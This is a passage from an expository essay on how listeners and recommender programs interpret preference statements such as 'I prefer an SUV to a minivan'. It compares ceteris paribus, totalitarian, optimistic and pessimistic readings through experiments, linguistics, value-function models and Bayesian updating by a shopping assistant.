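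The totalitarian reading satisfies the postulate in this example but not in general, because descriptions can overlap. Suppose she prefers "a sunroof or heated seats" to a tow bar. A car with heated seats and a tow bar fits both descriptions, so the expansion rule leaves it out. But if it doesn't have a sunroof, it belongs on the less preferred side of "a sunroof over a tow bar". Her original remark doesn't compare it with anything, and she may like it best. The totalitarian reading satisfies this postulate according to Kaci's closing summary, but not according to her table, and a counterexample by Patel supports the table.

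The ceteris paribus reading satisfies only two of the nine postulates, and it is the only one of the five readings that fails *syntax independence*. This postulate requires that replacing a description with a logically equivalent one make no difference. In Kaci's definition, the listener holds equal every attribute the statement doesn't mention, so mentioning an attribute can change the result. "An SUV" and "an SUV that is either cheap or expensive" describe the same four cars, but the longer phrase mentions price, so the dealer stops holding price equal. The remark then orders 8 pairs of cars instead of 4 and is consistent with 1,120 rankings instead of 2,520.

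This fits how customers talk, though a logician may see it as a defect because the extra words rule out no cars. Customers add such words when they want to say more than "other things being equal". Someone who tells a dealer that she would rather have an SUV, cheap or expensive, probably means that her preference holds even when the prices differ.

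## What speakers mean: evidence from language and experiments

Most claims about which reading is natural rest on intuition. Boutilier and colleagues, for example, describe ceteris paribus statements as intuitive for "users of all types". In 2009, da Silva Neves and Kaci pointed out that researchers had argued for particular readings only from theory or from the needs of an application. They ran what they describe as the first comparison based on psychological data.

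### Thirty students and eight menus

The participants were 30 first-year psychology students in Toulouse, all native French speakers with no training in logic. Each worked through a booklet and imagined composing a restaurant meal. They first ranked the eight menus that combine fish or meat, white or red wine, and cake or ice cream. Then they made 31 comparisons, one for each of the 28 pairs of menus and three between single items with nothing else specified: fish against meat, white wine against red, and cake against ice cream. They could also answer that two items were equally good or that they couldn't compare them, but the researchers discarded those answers.

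The researchers, not the students, worded the preference statements. They drew up a list of 18, such as "meat over fish" and "with red wine, meat over fish", and for each student kept the ones consistent with the menus that student preferred. This left between three and seven statements per student. A program then turned each student's statements into a ranking of the eight menus under each of four readings, and the researchers compared these rankings with the student's own.

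They used three measures. The first was how often a student's statements contradicted each other, so that no ranking fit them. The second was how far below first place the program ranked the student's favorite menu. The third was the average difference between the student's and the program's ranks across all the menus.

| Reading | Contradictory statements | Distance of favorite menu | Average distance, all menus |
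|---|---|---|---|
| Ceteris paribus | 36.6% | 1.5 | 2.44 |
| Totalitarian | 10% | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 0.62 | 2.54 |
| Optimistic | 0% | 0.55 | 2.53 |

A lower number means a better fit in every column. For favorite menus, the pessimistic reading did significantly better than the totalitarian one, which did significantly better than the ceteris paribus one. The small gap between the optimistic and pessimistic readings could be due to chance. Da Silva Neves and Kaci conclude that these two readings, which compare only the best or only the worst menus of each kind, are psychologically more plausible than the two main readings. They add that this doesn't mean everyone's preferences work this way in every situation.

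### Two percentages that don't fit together

The first column can't be right. The totalitarian reading implies the ceteris paribus one, so statements that contradict each other on the ceteris paribus reading must also do so on the totalitarian reading. Yet the table shows contradictions in 11 students on the ceteris paribus reading and in only 3 on the totalitarian one. The researchers' worked example fits the definitions, since its three remarks about fish, wine and dessert contradict each other only on the totalitarian reading.

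The program may have an error, or someone may have swapped the two labels. The last column is consistent with a swap. It covers 19 students, which is 30 minus 11, and these are presumably the students for whom every reading produced a ranking. If so, the 3 students for whom one reading failed must be among the 11 for whom the other failed, as we would expect if the 11 belonged to the totalitarian reading. But the sample sizes for the favorite menus are 26 for ceteris paribus and 29 for totalitarian, which don't fit either percentage.

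If someone swapped the whole columns of results, ceteris paribus would also have the better score for favorite menus, 0.83 instead of 1.5. This is only a guess, and the paper's text agrees with its table. But the 36.6% shouldn't count as evidence against the ceteris paribus reading until somebody explains it.

### Why ties matter

The scores for favorite menus have a different problem, because tied menus share a rank. A program that tied all eight would rank everybody's favorite first and get a perfect score of zero.

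The optimistic procedure produces many ties. In the worked example, it sorts the eight menus into three ranks of one, five and two menus, while the ceteris paribus procedure sorts them into five ranks of one, two, two, two and one. If we pick a student's favorite menu at random, it is on average 1.1 ranks below first place in the optimistic ranking and 2 ranks below in the ceteris paribus one. This gives the optimistic reading a large advantage that is unrelated to how students think.

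The average over all menus has the opposite bias. If a student numbers the menus from 1 to 8 and the program only uses ranks 1 to 3, it will be far off on her least favorite menus. A random ranking would be, on average, 2.7 ranks away from the optimistic ranking in the worked example and 2.4 from the ceteris paribus one. The experiment's averages were 2.53 and 2.44. The students' statements varied, so their rankings won't all have had as many ties as the example, but these averages are close to chance.

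Da Silva Neves and Kaci say that this last measure broadly confirms the others. However, on this measure the totalitarian ranking was significantly closer to the students' own than the pessimistic ranking was, which is the reverse of the earlier results.

### How the statements got onto the list

We need to choose a reading of "fish over meat" before we can decide whether it is consistent with a student's choices. If she chooses fish over meat whenever the rest of the menu is the same, but takes meat with ice cream over fish with cake, the statement fits her choices only on the ceteris paribus reading. The researchers' rule that a statement must be consistent with the menus she prefers doesn't specify which reading they would apply.

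The rule seems to have been strict. Two unconditional statements about different attributes contradict each other on the totalitarian reading. If only three students had contradictory statements on that reading, at least 27 had no more than one unconditional statement left on their list. If we swap the two percentages, that is still true of at least 19. So most of the statements in the experiment were conditional, and it provides little evidence about plain remarks like "I prefer fish to meat".

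The list of 18 also leaves out preferences between wines for a given dish, though it includes preferences between dishes for a given wine. Many people want white wine with fish and red with meat, but the researchers could not record that preference in its usual form.

The researchers collected better data than they used. Every student answered "fish or meat?" with nothing else specified, and also compared each of the four fish menus with each of the four meat menus. If the students who answered "fish" nearly always chose the fish menu across these 16 comparisons, the totalitarian reading would be a safe guess about people who give that answer. If they chose fish in the 4 pairs with the same wine and dessert but often switched when either differed, only the ceteris paribus reading would be safe. If many of them chose meat in one of the 4 matched pairs, even that reading would be too strong.

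Some respondents will probably fall into the last group. A student whose favorite meal is meat with red wine will probably picture a meat dish when she reads "white or red?" in the booklet and answer "red", even though she would choose white with fish. Her answer is sincere but false on the ceteris paribus reading, because it depends on a dish the question didn't mention. Similarly, a car buyer may picture an SUV and a minivan at their usual prices. An interviewer who wants her opinion of the type alone has to mention the prices, so he can't ask just the simple question.

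Kaci and Raufaste (2014), in *A Psychological Analysis of Preference Semantics in Conditional Logics for Preference Representation*, revisited the comparison and also judged the readings by their closeness to human behavior. This standard is useful to a designer who wants good recommendations, but it is a less direct guide to what people mean, because a program can predict a student's favorite menu well by making assumptions she never expressed. A more direct experiment would tell people that Anna prefers an SUV to a minivan, then ask whether she would take an expensive SUV over a cheap minivan, with "can't tell" as a possible answer. People who gave the statement a totalitarian reading would say yes, while those who gave it a ceteris paribus reading would say they can't tell.

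### What people write when someone asks what they want

Patel first looked for the two readings in 71 written French dialogues from a project on computerized directory inquiries. In each dialogue, a user looks for a business in Paris, and an operator asks questions until the request is precise enough to search the yellow pages. Patel marked 206 expressions of preference and found only forms of the totalitarian reading.

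This sounds like strong support for the totalitarian reading, but a user with several preferences can easily contradict herself on that reading.

Patel works through a dialogue in which a user wants to eat in the west of Paris, and wants something exotic but not too spicy. The operator forgets about the location and offers four restaurants. The user picks the Hungarian one, then notices that it is in the wrong part of the city. There are no other Hungarian restaurants in Paris, so the user settles for a Russian one in the 15th arrondissement. Patel translates the user's wishes into three statements and shows that they are contradictory on the totalitarian reading. They are consistent on the ceteris paribus, optimistic and pessimistic readings, and a restaurant like the Russian one ranks highest.

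The choice doesn't support Patel's further inference that the user cared more about the location than the food. In Patel's coding, the Russian restaurant has everything the user asked for, and the Hungarian one lacks only the location. The two are a matched pair, so even the most cautious listener would predict that the user takes the Russian one.

So "only forms of the totalitarian reading" describes the wording better than the meaning. To recognize a reading from the wording, Patel proposes a set of cues:

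| Reading | Cues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian | emphatic words such as "very" | "I definitely want to be in London" |
| Ceteris paribus | "all else equal", "when it comes down to" | London over Paris for universities of equal rank |
| Optimistic or pessimistic | "but", "however", a rule with an exception | Windows over MacOS, except on a small laptop |

The ceteris paribus cues are the most reliable, because a speaker who says "all else equal" has stated which reading she means. Emphasis is a poor cue for the totalitarian reading. A speaker who says "definitely" shows how sure she is or how much she cares, but not which other differences she would overlook. A student may be sure that she prefers London to Paris and still choose an excellent university in Paris over a bad one in London.

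The cues for the optimistic and pessimistic readings are harder to apply. Patel lists emphatic words as a cue for both the pessimistic and totalitarian readings, so they can't distinguish the two. Patel also treats negation as a cue for the pessimistic reading in one part of the thesis, with the example "It will certainly not be a Paris university", and for the optimistic reading in another.

Patel then tried the cues on new data. Online, 56 people answered nine questions about a laptop they might buy, on topics such as price, operating system, screen size and battery life. Patel found 535 expressions of preference in their answers and sorted them by form:

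| Form of answer | Share | Readings Patel considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as "not very" | 33.1% | totalitarian, ceteris paribus |
| A number, such as a budget | 33.6% | any |
| Naming what the person wants | 18.1% | totalitarian, ceteris paribus |
| Comparing two values | 8.9% | optimistic, pessimistic |
| With a condition | 5.2% | optimistic, pessimistic |

Every form of answer allows more than one reading. About half of the expressions could be either totalitarian or ceteris paribus, the same two readings the dealer has to choose between. Patel notes that settling such cases would take follow-up questions, which this test didn't include. Patel treats the test as a proof of concept and didn't check how accurate the sorting was.

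Fewer than 50 of the 535 expressions compared two values, as in "I would prefer Windows 8 to MacOS", which has the same form as "I prefer an SUV to a minivan". Patel assigns this form to the optimistic and pessimistic readings, although the thesis elsewhere calls the totalitarian and ceteris paribus readings the most natural. The assignment makes sense when a remark includes an exception, but nothing in a plain comparison supports it. A condition doesn't require it either, since CP-nets give conditional preferences a ceteris paribus reading.

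The answers contain few comparisons. People who answer questions about a purchase mostly name what they want and don't mention the alternative. They also borrow words from the questions, as Patel observes. The word counts cover both questions and answers. "Necessary" and "particular" each appear in one of the nine questions, and each occurs 56 times, once per contributor. We therefore can't learn much from the test about how people use "prefer" unprompted.

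One contributor did give a hint, adding "Bigger the better" after asking for a screen between 15 and 17 inches. Patel suggests a ceteris paribus reading, on which the contributor prefers the larger screen when two laptops are otherwise similar. That must be right for anyone with a budget. The contributor had answered a question about price shortly before, and surely didn't mean that any 17-inch laptop is better than any 15-inch one regardless of price.

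### Prawns, chicken and what else is on the menu

Patel mentions another reason why wording alone is a poor guide. In a product review, "I prefer Intel to AMD" may just mean that Intel is better. Someone choosing a laptop can use the same sentence to tell the seller which laptops to show her, and what it asserts then depends on the choice she faces.

In the philosophy of language, *On Preferring* (Blumberg 2022) builds context dependence into the meaning of the verb "prefer". On this account, whether someone prefers one thing to another depends not only on the two things but also on the *alternatives*, the possibilities that are relevant in the context.

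Suppose a diner likes grilled prawns best, then roast chicken, then prawn curry. In a restaurant that serves grilled prawns and roast chicken, she can truthfully say that she prefers prawns to chicken. In another that serves prawn curry and roast chicken, she can truthfully say that she prefers chicken to prawns, even though her ranking of the dishes hasn't changed. If we ignore the context and apply the totalitarian reading to all three dishes, both remarks are false, because she likes the chicken less than one prawn dish and more than the other.

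Hansson also starts from a set of alternatives, but he uses it to build a logic of preference. Blumberg's claim is about the English word "prefers", so if it is right, a listener who ignores the context misunderstands the sentence itself. A customer who has just driven one SUV and one minivan may be comparing only those two cars when she tells the dealer "I prefer the SUV". If so, the dealer shouldn't use her statement to rank the other six cars.

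Context won't always show which reading the speaker means. If the customer has walked past all eight cars and then says she prefers an SUV to a minivan, all eight are relevant, but the dealer still doesn't know whether she would take an expensive SUV over a cheap minivan.

### "Any", "always" and "generally"

The philosopher Paul Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), distinguished what a sentence means from what a listener infers from the speaker's choice to say it. If a speaker can withdraw an inference without contradicting herself, it wasn't part of the meaning. We can apply this test to the SUV remark:

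1. "I prefer an SUV to a minivan, but I'd take a cheap minivan over an expensive SUV." This sounds fine, so the totalitarian reading isn't the literal meaning.
2. "I prefer an SUV to a minivan, except that if both were expensive manuals I'd take the minivan." This also sounds acceptable. Even the ceteris paribus reading, which allows no exceptions, seems a little too strong.
3. "I prefer an SUV to a minivan, but I'd always take the minivan if they were otherwise the same." This sounds like a contradiction, or at least needs a lot of explaining.

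The test relies on an English speaker's intuition, and people may disagree about the second sentence. If these judgments are right, the literal meaning is somewhat weaker than the ceteris paribus reading, something like "in most matched pairs, I prefer the SUV".

The word "generally" makes this weaker meaning explicit. Suppose a customer who says "I generally prefer an SUV" means that she prefers the SUV in at least three of the four matched pairs. Then 12,600 of the 40,320 possible rankings fit her remark, five times as many as fit the ceteris paribus reading. We can't infer her preference in any particular pair, because any of the four could be the exception.

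"Always" rules out exceptions, so a customer who says she always prefers an SUV can't add that she would take the minivan if both were expensive manuals. But "always" doesn't turn the ceteris paribus reading into the totalitarian one, because she may mean that she prefers the SUV at every price, as long as both cars cost the same. "Whatever the price" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean "whatever price the two cars share", which determines her preference in 4 pairs of cars, or "whatever each of them costs", which determines it in 8.

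"Any" works differently because it applies to the cars themselves. "I prefer any SUV to any minivan" covers all 16 pairs of an SUV and a minivan, so adding "but I'd take a cheap minivan over an expensive SUV" now contradicts it. If she uses "any" only once, as in "I'd take any SUV over that minivan", her statement covers only the 4 pairs that include that minivan.

### What listeners make of silence

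Grice also explained how listeners get from the literal meaning to what the speaker wants to convey. They assume she is cooperating, which includes saying what is relevant and giving as much information as the conversation needs. When she says less than they expect, they look for a reason.

This assumption seems to justify treating a customer's silence about price as indifference, but it also supports the opposite conclusion. If price made no difference to her, she could have told the dealer so by adding one word and saying "any SUV". She didn't, so he can also conclude that she wasn't willing to make that stronger claim.

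This more cautious conclusion seems safer when she volunteers the remark, because a customer thinking about the type of car has no particular reason to mention price.

The dealer can infer more if price has just come up. Suppose he points to two cars and tells her that the SUV costs $8,000 more than the minivan. If she replies "I prefer the SUV", he can assume that she would pay the extra $8,000, because a relevant answer has to take that difference into account. He still can't assume that she would pay $15,000 more.

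Listeners also tend to assume that the speaker has a complete preference and has expressed only part of it. Patel cites psychologists who think people construct their preferences while answering questions. A customer who has never compared an expensive SUV with a cheap minivan may not have a preference between them when she says she prefers SUVs. She can form one when the dealer asks, and it may depend on whether he starts with the price or the test drive.

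## How each reading constrains a value function

A program that has to sort thousands of products usually uses a value function, because it can score each product once and sort by score. When the program learns that a customer prefers an SUV to a minivan, the reading of that preference determines which value functions the program rules out.

The simplest kind of value function is *additive*: each attribute contributes a number, and the value of a car is the sum. Suppose an SUV is worth *a* more to the customer than a minivan, a low price *b* more than a high one, and an automatic *c* more than a manual. A negative number means that she prefers the other value. If we compare any SUV with any minivan, the SUV leads by

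*a* + *b* × (price difference) + *c* × (transmission difference).

The price difference is 1 if only the SUV is cheap, −1 if only the minivan is cheap, and 0 if the prices match. The transmission difference is defined the same way, with "automatic" in place of "cheap".

In a matched pair, both differences are 0 and the lead is *a*. The ceteris paribus reading therefore requires only

*a* > 0.

The totalitarian reading requires a positive lead in all 16 pairs. The hardest pair for the SUV is the one where the minivan has the price and transmission she likes and the SUV has neither. The lead there is *a* − |*b*| − |*c*|, so the reading requires

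*a* > |*b*| + |*c*|.

The bars remove any minus sign, since it doesn't matter which price or transmission she likes, only how much she cares.

If a customer has *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, her remark is true on the ceteris paribus reading, because 3 is more than 0, but false on the totalitarian reading, because 3 is less than 6. She prefers the SUV in 12 of the 16 pairs. In the other four, the SUV is expensive and the minivan is cheap, and she prefers the minivan by up to 3 points. She could truthfully say that she prefers an SUV whatever the transmissions, because that partial reading, from Wilson's language, requires only *a* > |*c*|.

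Several other readings are equivalent to the ceteris paribus one if her value function is additive. Her favorite SUV and her favorite minivan then have the same price and transmission, so the optimistic reading also reduces to *a* > 0. The pessimistic reading does too, as does the average reading if all eight cars are equally likely. A program that assumes an additive value function doesn't have to choose among these readings, but it still has to choose between them and the totalitarian one.

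### How often the stronger condition holds

To find out how demanding the totalitarian condition is, we need to assume something about how customers' weights vary. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. If the ceteris paribus condition holds, *a* is uniform between 0 and 1, as |*b*| and |*c*| always are. We can then treat |*b*| and |*c*| as the coordinates of a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The totalitarian condition holds if the point falls in the corner triangle where the coordinates add up to less than *a*. That triangle has area *a*²/2, and averaging over *a* gives

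∫₀¹ *a*²/2 d*a* = 1/6.

So the totalitarian condition holds for one in six of the customers who satisfy the ceteris paribus condition. With *k* other two-valued attributes, the triangle becomes a *k*-dimensional corner of volume *aᵏ*/*k*!, and the average is 1/(*k* + 1)!. This is 1/24 for three other attributes and 1/3,628,800 for nine, as in the catalog with ten attributes.

These figures depend on the assumed prior. If the weight on type could be as large as 2 while the others stayed between −1 and 1, the figure for the eight cars would rise from 1/6 to 1/2. If all 40,320 rankings were equally likely, the figure would be about 23%, since 576 of the 2,520 rankings that fit the ceteris paribus reading also fit the totalitarian one. The figure falls steeply as attributes are added because the prior assumes that each new attribute can matter as much as the type of car. Most features in a real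 catalog, such as the number of cup holders, presumably matter much less.

### Separating the remark from the prior

Suppose the dealer has an expensive SUV and a cheap minivan with the same transmission. On the ceteris paribus reading, the remark doesn't determine which one the customer prefers. But a learner that starts with a prior over her preferences can still calculate a probability that she prefers the SUV.

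If all rankings are equally likely at the start, the probability is 5/6. Only the four cars with that transmission matter here, because the remark never links an automatic to a manual. Six of their 24 possible orders put each SUV above the minivan at the same price. For the cheap minivan to beat the expensive SUV, the order has to be

cheap SUV ≻ cheap minivan ≻ expensive SUV ≻ expensive minivan.

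That is one order out of six, so the SUV wins in the other five.

Under the additive prior, the probability that the expensive SUV is preferred to the cheap minivan is 3/4. The SUV is preferred when *a* > *b*, and the learner already knows that *a* is positive. Half the time *b* is negative, so *a* is larger. In the other half, *a* and *b* are both uniform between 0 and 1, so each is equally likely to be larger. The total is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

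Now the customer adds that she prefers a low price to a high one. This leaves two possible orders of the four cars, which differ only in whether the expensive SUV or the cheap minivan comes second, so the probability falls from 5/6 to 1/2. Under the additive prior, *b* is now certain to be positive. In that half of the cases, *a* and *b* are equally likely to be larger, so the probability is also 1/2.

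| What she has said | All rankings equally likely | Additive prior |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SUV over minivan | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| and low price over high | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A program that recommends the expensive SUV after the first remark behaves much like one with a totalitarian reading. After the second remark, a ceteris paribus learner becomes uncertain again, while no value function satisfies both remarks under the totalitarian reading, because *a* would have to be greater than |*b*| and *b* greater than |*a*|.

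The 5/6 and the 3/4 are also too high for real customers, because both priors assume that a customer is as likely to want a high price as a low one, which hardly any dealer believes. If we change the additive prior so that *b* is always positive, the probability is 1/4 before she says anything and 1/2 after the SUV remark, and her second remark leaves it at 1/2. A dealer with this prior uses the same reading as before, but he never becomes confident that she wants the expensive SUV.

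### Numbers from a graph

One way to build a value function is to start from the comparisons themselves. McGeachie and Doyle do this for ceteris paribus statements. Their method has three steps:

1. Translate each statement into patterns of 1s, 0s and stars. A star stands for any value, but the value must be the same on both sides. If the positions are type, price and transmission, the SUV remark becomes 1∗∗ ≻ 0∗∗.
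2. Draw the graph, with an arrow from better to worse for every pair that fits a pattern.
3. Give each option a number based on its position in the graph. One choice is the length of the longest path of arrows leading away from it, and another is the number of options it can reach.

The rule about stars enforces the ceteris paribus reading. Any value function the method produces satisfies every ceteris paribus statement the customer made, but it also has to give numbers to pairs she left undecided.

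McGeachie and Doyle leave out features that no statement mentions, so when the program has only the SUV remark, its graph has just two points, "SUV" and "minivan". Every SUV gets the value 1 and every minivan gets 0. The program therefore ranks every SUV above every minivan, as it would under the totalitarian reading, even though it uses the ceteris paribus reading.

The price remark corrects this. With the longest-path rule, the cheap SUV now gets 2, the expensive SUV and the cheap minivan each get 1, and the expensive minivan gets 0. If she also asks for an automatic, the value of a car is the number of wanted features it has. This gives all three features equal weight, though she never said they mattered equally. For the customer with weights of 3, 5 and 1, this count wrongly ranks the expensive automatic SUV above the cheap manual minivan.

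McGeachie and Doyle offer four numbering rules, and the choice matters most for options the customer hasn't mentioned. Suppose she says only that she prefers an automatic in a minivan. Under the longest-path rule, SUVs get 0, the same as a manual minivan, because no arrow leaves them. Another rule subtracts the length of the longest path *into* an option from the length of the longest path in the whole graph, so SUVs tie with the automatic minivan for first place. A third sorts the options into any order that respects the arrows, so the position of the SUVs is arbitrary.

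The graph can also become very large. McGeachie and Doyle give an example in which four statements about four features arrange all 16 options in a single chain. Each additional feature and statement doubles the chain's length. To reduce the work, their *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* combines a search for features whose contributions can be treated independently with a search for numbers that satisfy the constraints.

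### Adding up attributes or groups of attributes

An additive value function avoids the large graph by assuming independence from the start. Brafman and Domshlak write it as

V(X₁, ..., Xₙ) = V₁(X₁) + ... + Vₙ(Xₙ),

with a separate function for each attribute. Ten two-valued attributes then need 20 numbers instead of 1,024. Brafman and Domshlak illustrate the cost of this simplification with color and brand. Once we fix the color, its contribution is the same for every brand, so the customer must rank the brands the same way in every color.

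With the additive form, the programmer can require *a* > 0 for the ceteris paribus reading or *a* > |*b*| + |*c*| for the totalitarian one. But the form assumes that type is preferentially independent of the other attributes, so on the ceteris paribus reading, anyone who isn't indifferent between the two types can truthfully say "I prefer an SUV" or "I prefer a minivan."

An additive value function also requires preferences between groups of attributes to stay the same when the other attributes change. If a customer prefers a cheap manual to an expensive automatic among SUVs, she must do the same among minivans. Of the 48 rankings that fit her three remarks about SUVs, low prices and automatics, only 12 satisfy this requirement. Of all 40,320 possible strict rankings, only 96 have an additive value function, which is why the two priors gave different probabilities.

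A *generalized additive* function relaxes the assumption by letting one term depend on several attributes together. For a customer who likes different transmissions in different types of car, we can use one term for type and transmission and another for price. Suppose the first term has these values:

| | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| SUV | 6 | 3 |
| Minivan | 1 | 4 |

The ceteris paribus reading now requires the SUV to have the higher value in both columns. The SUV does for manuals but not for automatics, so her remark is false on that reading. Her remark is still true on the optimistic reading, because her best SUV gets 6 and her best minivan gets 4. It is also true on the pessimistic reading, because her worst SUV gets 3 and her worst minivan gets 1. The totalitarian reading would require the lowest SUV value to exceed the highest minivan value by more than |*b*|, so that no price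 difference could reverse the order.

The programmer has to decide which attributes share a term before the customer says anything. If he puts them all in one term, he makes no assumption about independence, but he again needs a table with a number for every car.

### Weights on every combination

Domshlak and Joachims developed a method that requires no such decision, and they tested it on film ratings. They give a weight to every combination of features, including single features. A cheap automatic SUV has seven combinations, such as "SUV", "cheap SUV" and "cheap automatic SUV", and its value is the sum of their weights. The eight cars have 26 combinations between them, and a catalog with ten two-valued attributes has 59,048.

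The program doesn't have to list all these weights. It can use the number of combinations two options share, which is 2*ᵐ* − 1 if they agree on *m* attributes. This shortcut, called a *kernel*, makes the calculation practical for large catalogs.

The method turns a general statement into a comparison between the weights of the combinations it mentions. For the SUV remark, the weight on "SUV" must be greater than the weight on "minivan". The program then looks for the weights with the lowest sum of squares that satisfy all such comparisons by a fixed margin.

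By itself, this comparison doesn't exclude any ranking, so it enforces neither of the two main readings. We can add 10 to the weight on "SUV" and subtract 10 from the weights on both "automatic SUV" and "manual SUV" without changing the value of any car, since every SUV is one or the other. So for any ranking, we can find weights that produce it and still satisfy the comparison.

Because the program favors small weights, the SUV remark alone, with a margin of 1, gives "SUV" a weight of 1/2, "minivan" a weight of −1/2, and every other feature a weight of zero. The program then ranks every SUV above every minivan. If the customer adds that she prefers a low price, the expensive SUV and the cheap minivan tie. These results agree with those from McGeachie and Doyle's graph.

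The method can also handle an exception that would contradict the general preference on either main reading. Suppose the customer prefers an SUV to a minivan, except that with an automatic she prefers the minivan. The program keeps the weights of 1/2 for "SUV" and −1/2 for "minivan", and gives "automatic SUV" a weight of −1 and "automatic minivan" a weight of 1. The SUV then scores higher among manuals and the minivan scores higher among automatics. The program does not assume that type is independent of transmission, but a designer who wants to guarantee that the SUV scores higher in every matched pair would have to add those comparisons separately.

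### Learning what has to be equal

So far the learner has started from a statement and a fixed reading. In *From Preferences over Objects to Preferences over Concepts* (2012), Obiedkov instead starts with a person's observed choices between particular options and looks for general statements that fit them, along with the attributes that must be equal for each statement to hold.

Obiedkov's slides, *Learning Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, apply the method to five cars, adapted from an example by Brafman and Domshlak:

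| Type | Exterior | Interior |
|---|---|---|
| Minivan | white | bright |
| Minivan | white | dark |
| Minivan | red | dark |
| SUV | white | dark |
| SUV | red | dark |

This buyer leans toward minivans. The program checks how far it can generalize by going through these steps:

1. It lists every ordered pair of cars and records the features of each car, the features on which they agree, and whether the second car is at least as good as the first.
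2. It tests "minivans over SUVs" with nothing held equal, which is the totalitarian reading in its "at least as good as" form. The rule fails, because the minivan with the bright interior isn't at least as good as both SUVs.
3. It tests the rule with the interior color held equal. Both SUVs have dark interiors, so this excludes the bright minivan, and the rule holds in all the remaining pairs.
4. It keeps the rules that would fail if it removed any of their conditions.

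The result is "I prefer minivans to SUVs with the same interior color", with the exterior color free to vary. It covers four of the six minivan-SUV pairs, while holding both colors equal would cover only two. In Wilson's language the speaker has to state such a restriction, but here the program infers it from the buyer's choices.

In the slides' next example, the buyer wants a new red car with a bright interior and is choosing between a minivan and an SUV. Both have the same interior color, so the rule predicts that she will choose the minivan.

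Obiedkov points out that the data also satisfy the rule that an SUV with a bright interior is at least as good as any minivan, because none of the five cars is such an SUV. This rule predicts the opposite choice. To avoid this problem, Obiedkov proposes using a rule only if at least one observed pair of cars meets its conditions.

This removes the bad rule, but the remaining prediction is still a guess because all the pairs that support the minivan rule have dark interiors. The buyer has never shown how she would choose between a minivan and an SUV when both have bright interiors.

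Obiedkov's paper addresses this problem with an example about lunches. In the data, the diner likes every lunch with vegetables at least as much as every lunch with pork. But all the pork lunches come with chocolate mousse, so perhaps she just dislikes pork with mousse. The more cautious rule is that she prefers vegetables to pork with chocolate mousse. If we treat the cars the same way, the rule becomes "I prefer minivans with dark interiors to SUVs with dark interiors", which no longer applies to the red car with the bright interior.

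The number of possible rules can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. A later paper, *Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (Obiedkov, 2013), shows that a program can compare two new options without listing every rule. It can search for a suitable rule for that pair in time that grows only polynomially with the amount of data.

The method needs enough data, and the data must be clean. A single choice that goes against a rule eliminates that rule, even if the buyer was distracted or changed her mind. Obiedkov suggests allowing some exceptions when many observations support a rule. His slides list an experimental evaluation as future work.

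He also suggests replacing "equal" with "at least as good" for attributes that have a natural order. In one of his examples, a traveler prefers the cheaper of two ways to travel, provided it is at least as fast. Requiring equal speeds would exclude a train that is cheaper and faster than the bus, although the traveler would obviously take it.

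## Learning from what people say: inferring the reading and asking when unsure

Suppose a shopping assistant program chooses which cars to show a customer, and she tells it that she prefers an SUV to a minivan. If the assistant wrongly adopts the totalitarian reading, it hides a cheap minivan she would have chosen. If it wrongly adopts the ceteris paribus reading, it keeps offering minivans to someone who rejects them all.

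### What each mistake costs

If a shop hides a minivan from a customer who values an SUV at $5,000 more, and she pays $8,000 more for the SUV, she ends up $3,000 worse off than if she had bought the minivan. She is unlikely to complain, and the shop's records show only that she said she preferred SUVs and then bought one. Anyone who checks the totalitarian reading against those records will find that it predicted her purchase correctly.

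Offering unwanted minivans usually does less harm, and the customer notices them at once. She scrolls past them or types "no minivans", and the assistant can learn from either response. But the harm adds up if minivans fill half of every page, because she may go to another site.

The comparison changes if the assistant acts without showing her the options. An assistant that books rental cars by itself might book a cheap minivan for someone who would never drive one, and she would only find out at the rental desk. Developers can overlook this mistake too. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) studies programs that advise people on what they could change after an algorithm has turned them down, for instance for a loan. Developers who test such a program as if every limit were flexible can greatly overestimate how well it serves people whose limits are firm.

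Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, argue that applying a preference where it doesn't belong is worse than missing one, because a missed preference makes an answer less helpful, while a misapplied one can show unwanted or sensitive content to the wrong people. Some evidence suggests that users dislike heavy-handed personalization. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users compared answers that drew on a stored memory with answers that didn't. They preferred the answer with memory in 43.3% of comparisons when the prompt called for restraint, but in only 34.6% when it pushed for personalization. These users saw both answers, though, whereas a customer who sees only the filtered list has nothing to compare it with.

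### Treating the reading as unknown

The assistant can give each reading a probability and revise the probabilities as evidence comes in, rather than commit to one reading. Suppose it starts with 30% for the totalitarian reading and 70% for the ceteris paribus one, then offers the customer an expensive SUV and a cheap minivan with the same transmission. She is certain to take the SUV under the totalitarian reading. Under the ceteris paribus reading, the chance is 3/4 if we use the additive prior, which treats her as equally likely to want a high or a low price.

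She takes the SUV. The assistant updates like this:

1. The totalitarian reading contributes 0.30 × 1 = 0.30.
2. The ceteris paribus reading contributes 0.70 × 3/4 = 0.525.
3. The new probability of the totalitarian reading is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.525), or about 36%.

If a customer chooses the SUV, the probability of the totalitarian reading rises by only six percentage points, because most customers who meant the weaker ceteris paribus claim would have chosen the SUV too. If she chooses the minivan, the totalitarian reading is ruled out, provided she never chooses by mistake. If she picks the wrong car 5% of the time, choosing the minivan lowers the reading's probability to about 7%.

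Even if she meant only the ceteris paribus claim, she may still prefer any SUV to any minivan. Under the same prior, one in six customers who meant only that claim have this preference. The probability that she has it is therefore 0.30 + 0.70/6, or 42%, before she chooses, and 51% after she takes the SUV. The assistant needs this probability to decide whether to hide the minivans.

Wording can be stronger evidence than a choice. Suppose people who mean the totalitarian reading are ten times as likely to say "any SUV" as people who don't. Hearing "any" would then raise the probability of that reading from 30% to 81%. Context also matters. If she made her remark while looking at an expensive SUV and a cheap minivan, the assistant can treat the remark as a choice between those two cars.

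Even a fairly confident assistant should hesitate to hide anything. At the start, the chance that she would take the cheap minivan is 0.70 × 1/4 = 17.5%. If missing it would cost her $3,000, hiding it costs her $525 on average. Hiding it makes sense only if seeing it would bother the other 82.5% of customers at least as much as losing about $640 each.

### Choosing the next question

The assistant learned little from her choice of the SUV because both readings made it likely. It can learn more from a pair on which the readings disagree, and it can find better pairs once it knows what else she likes:

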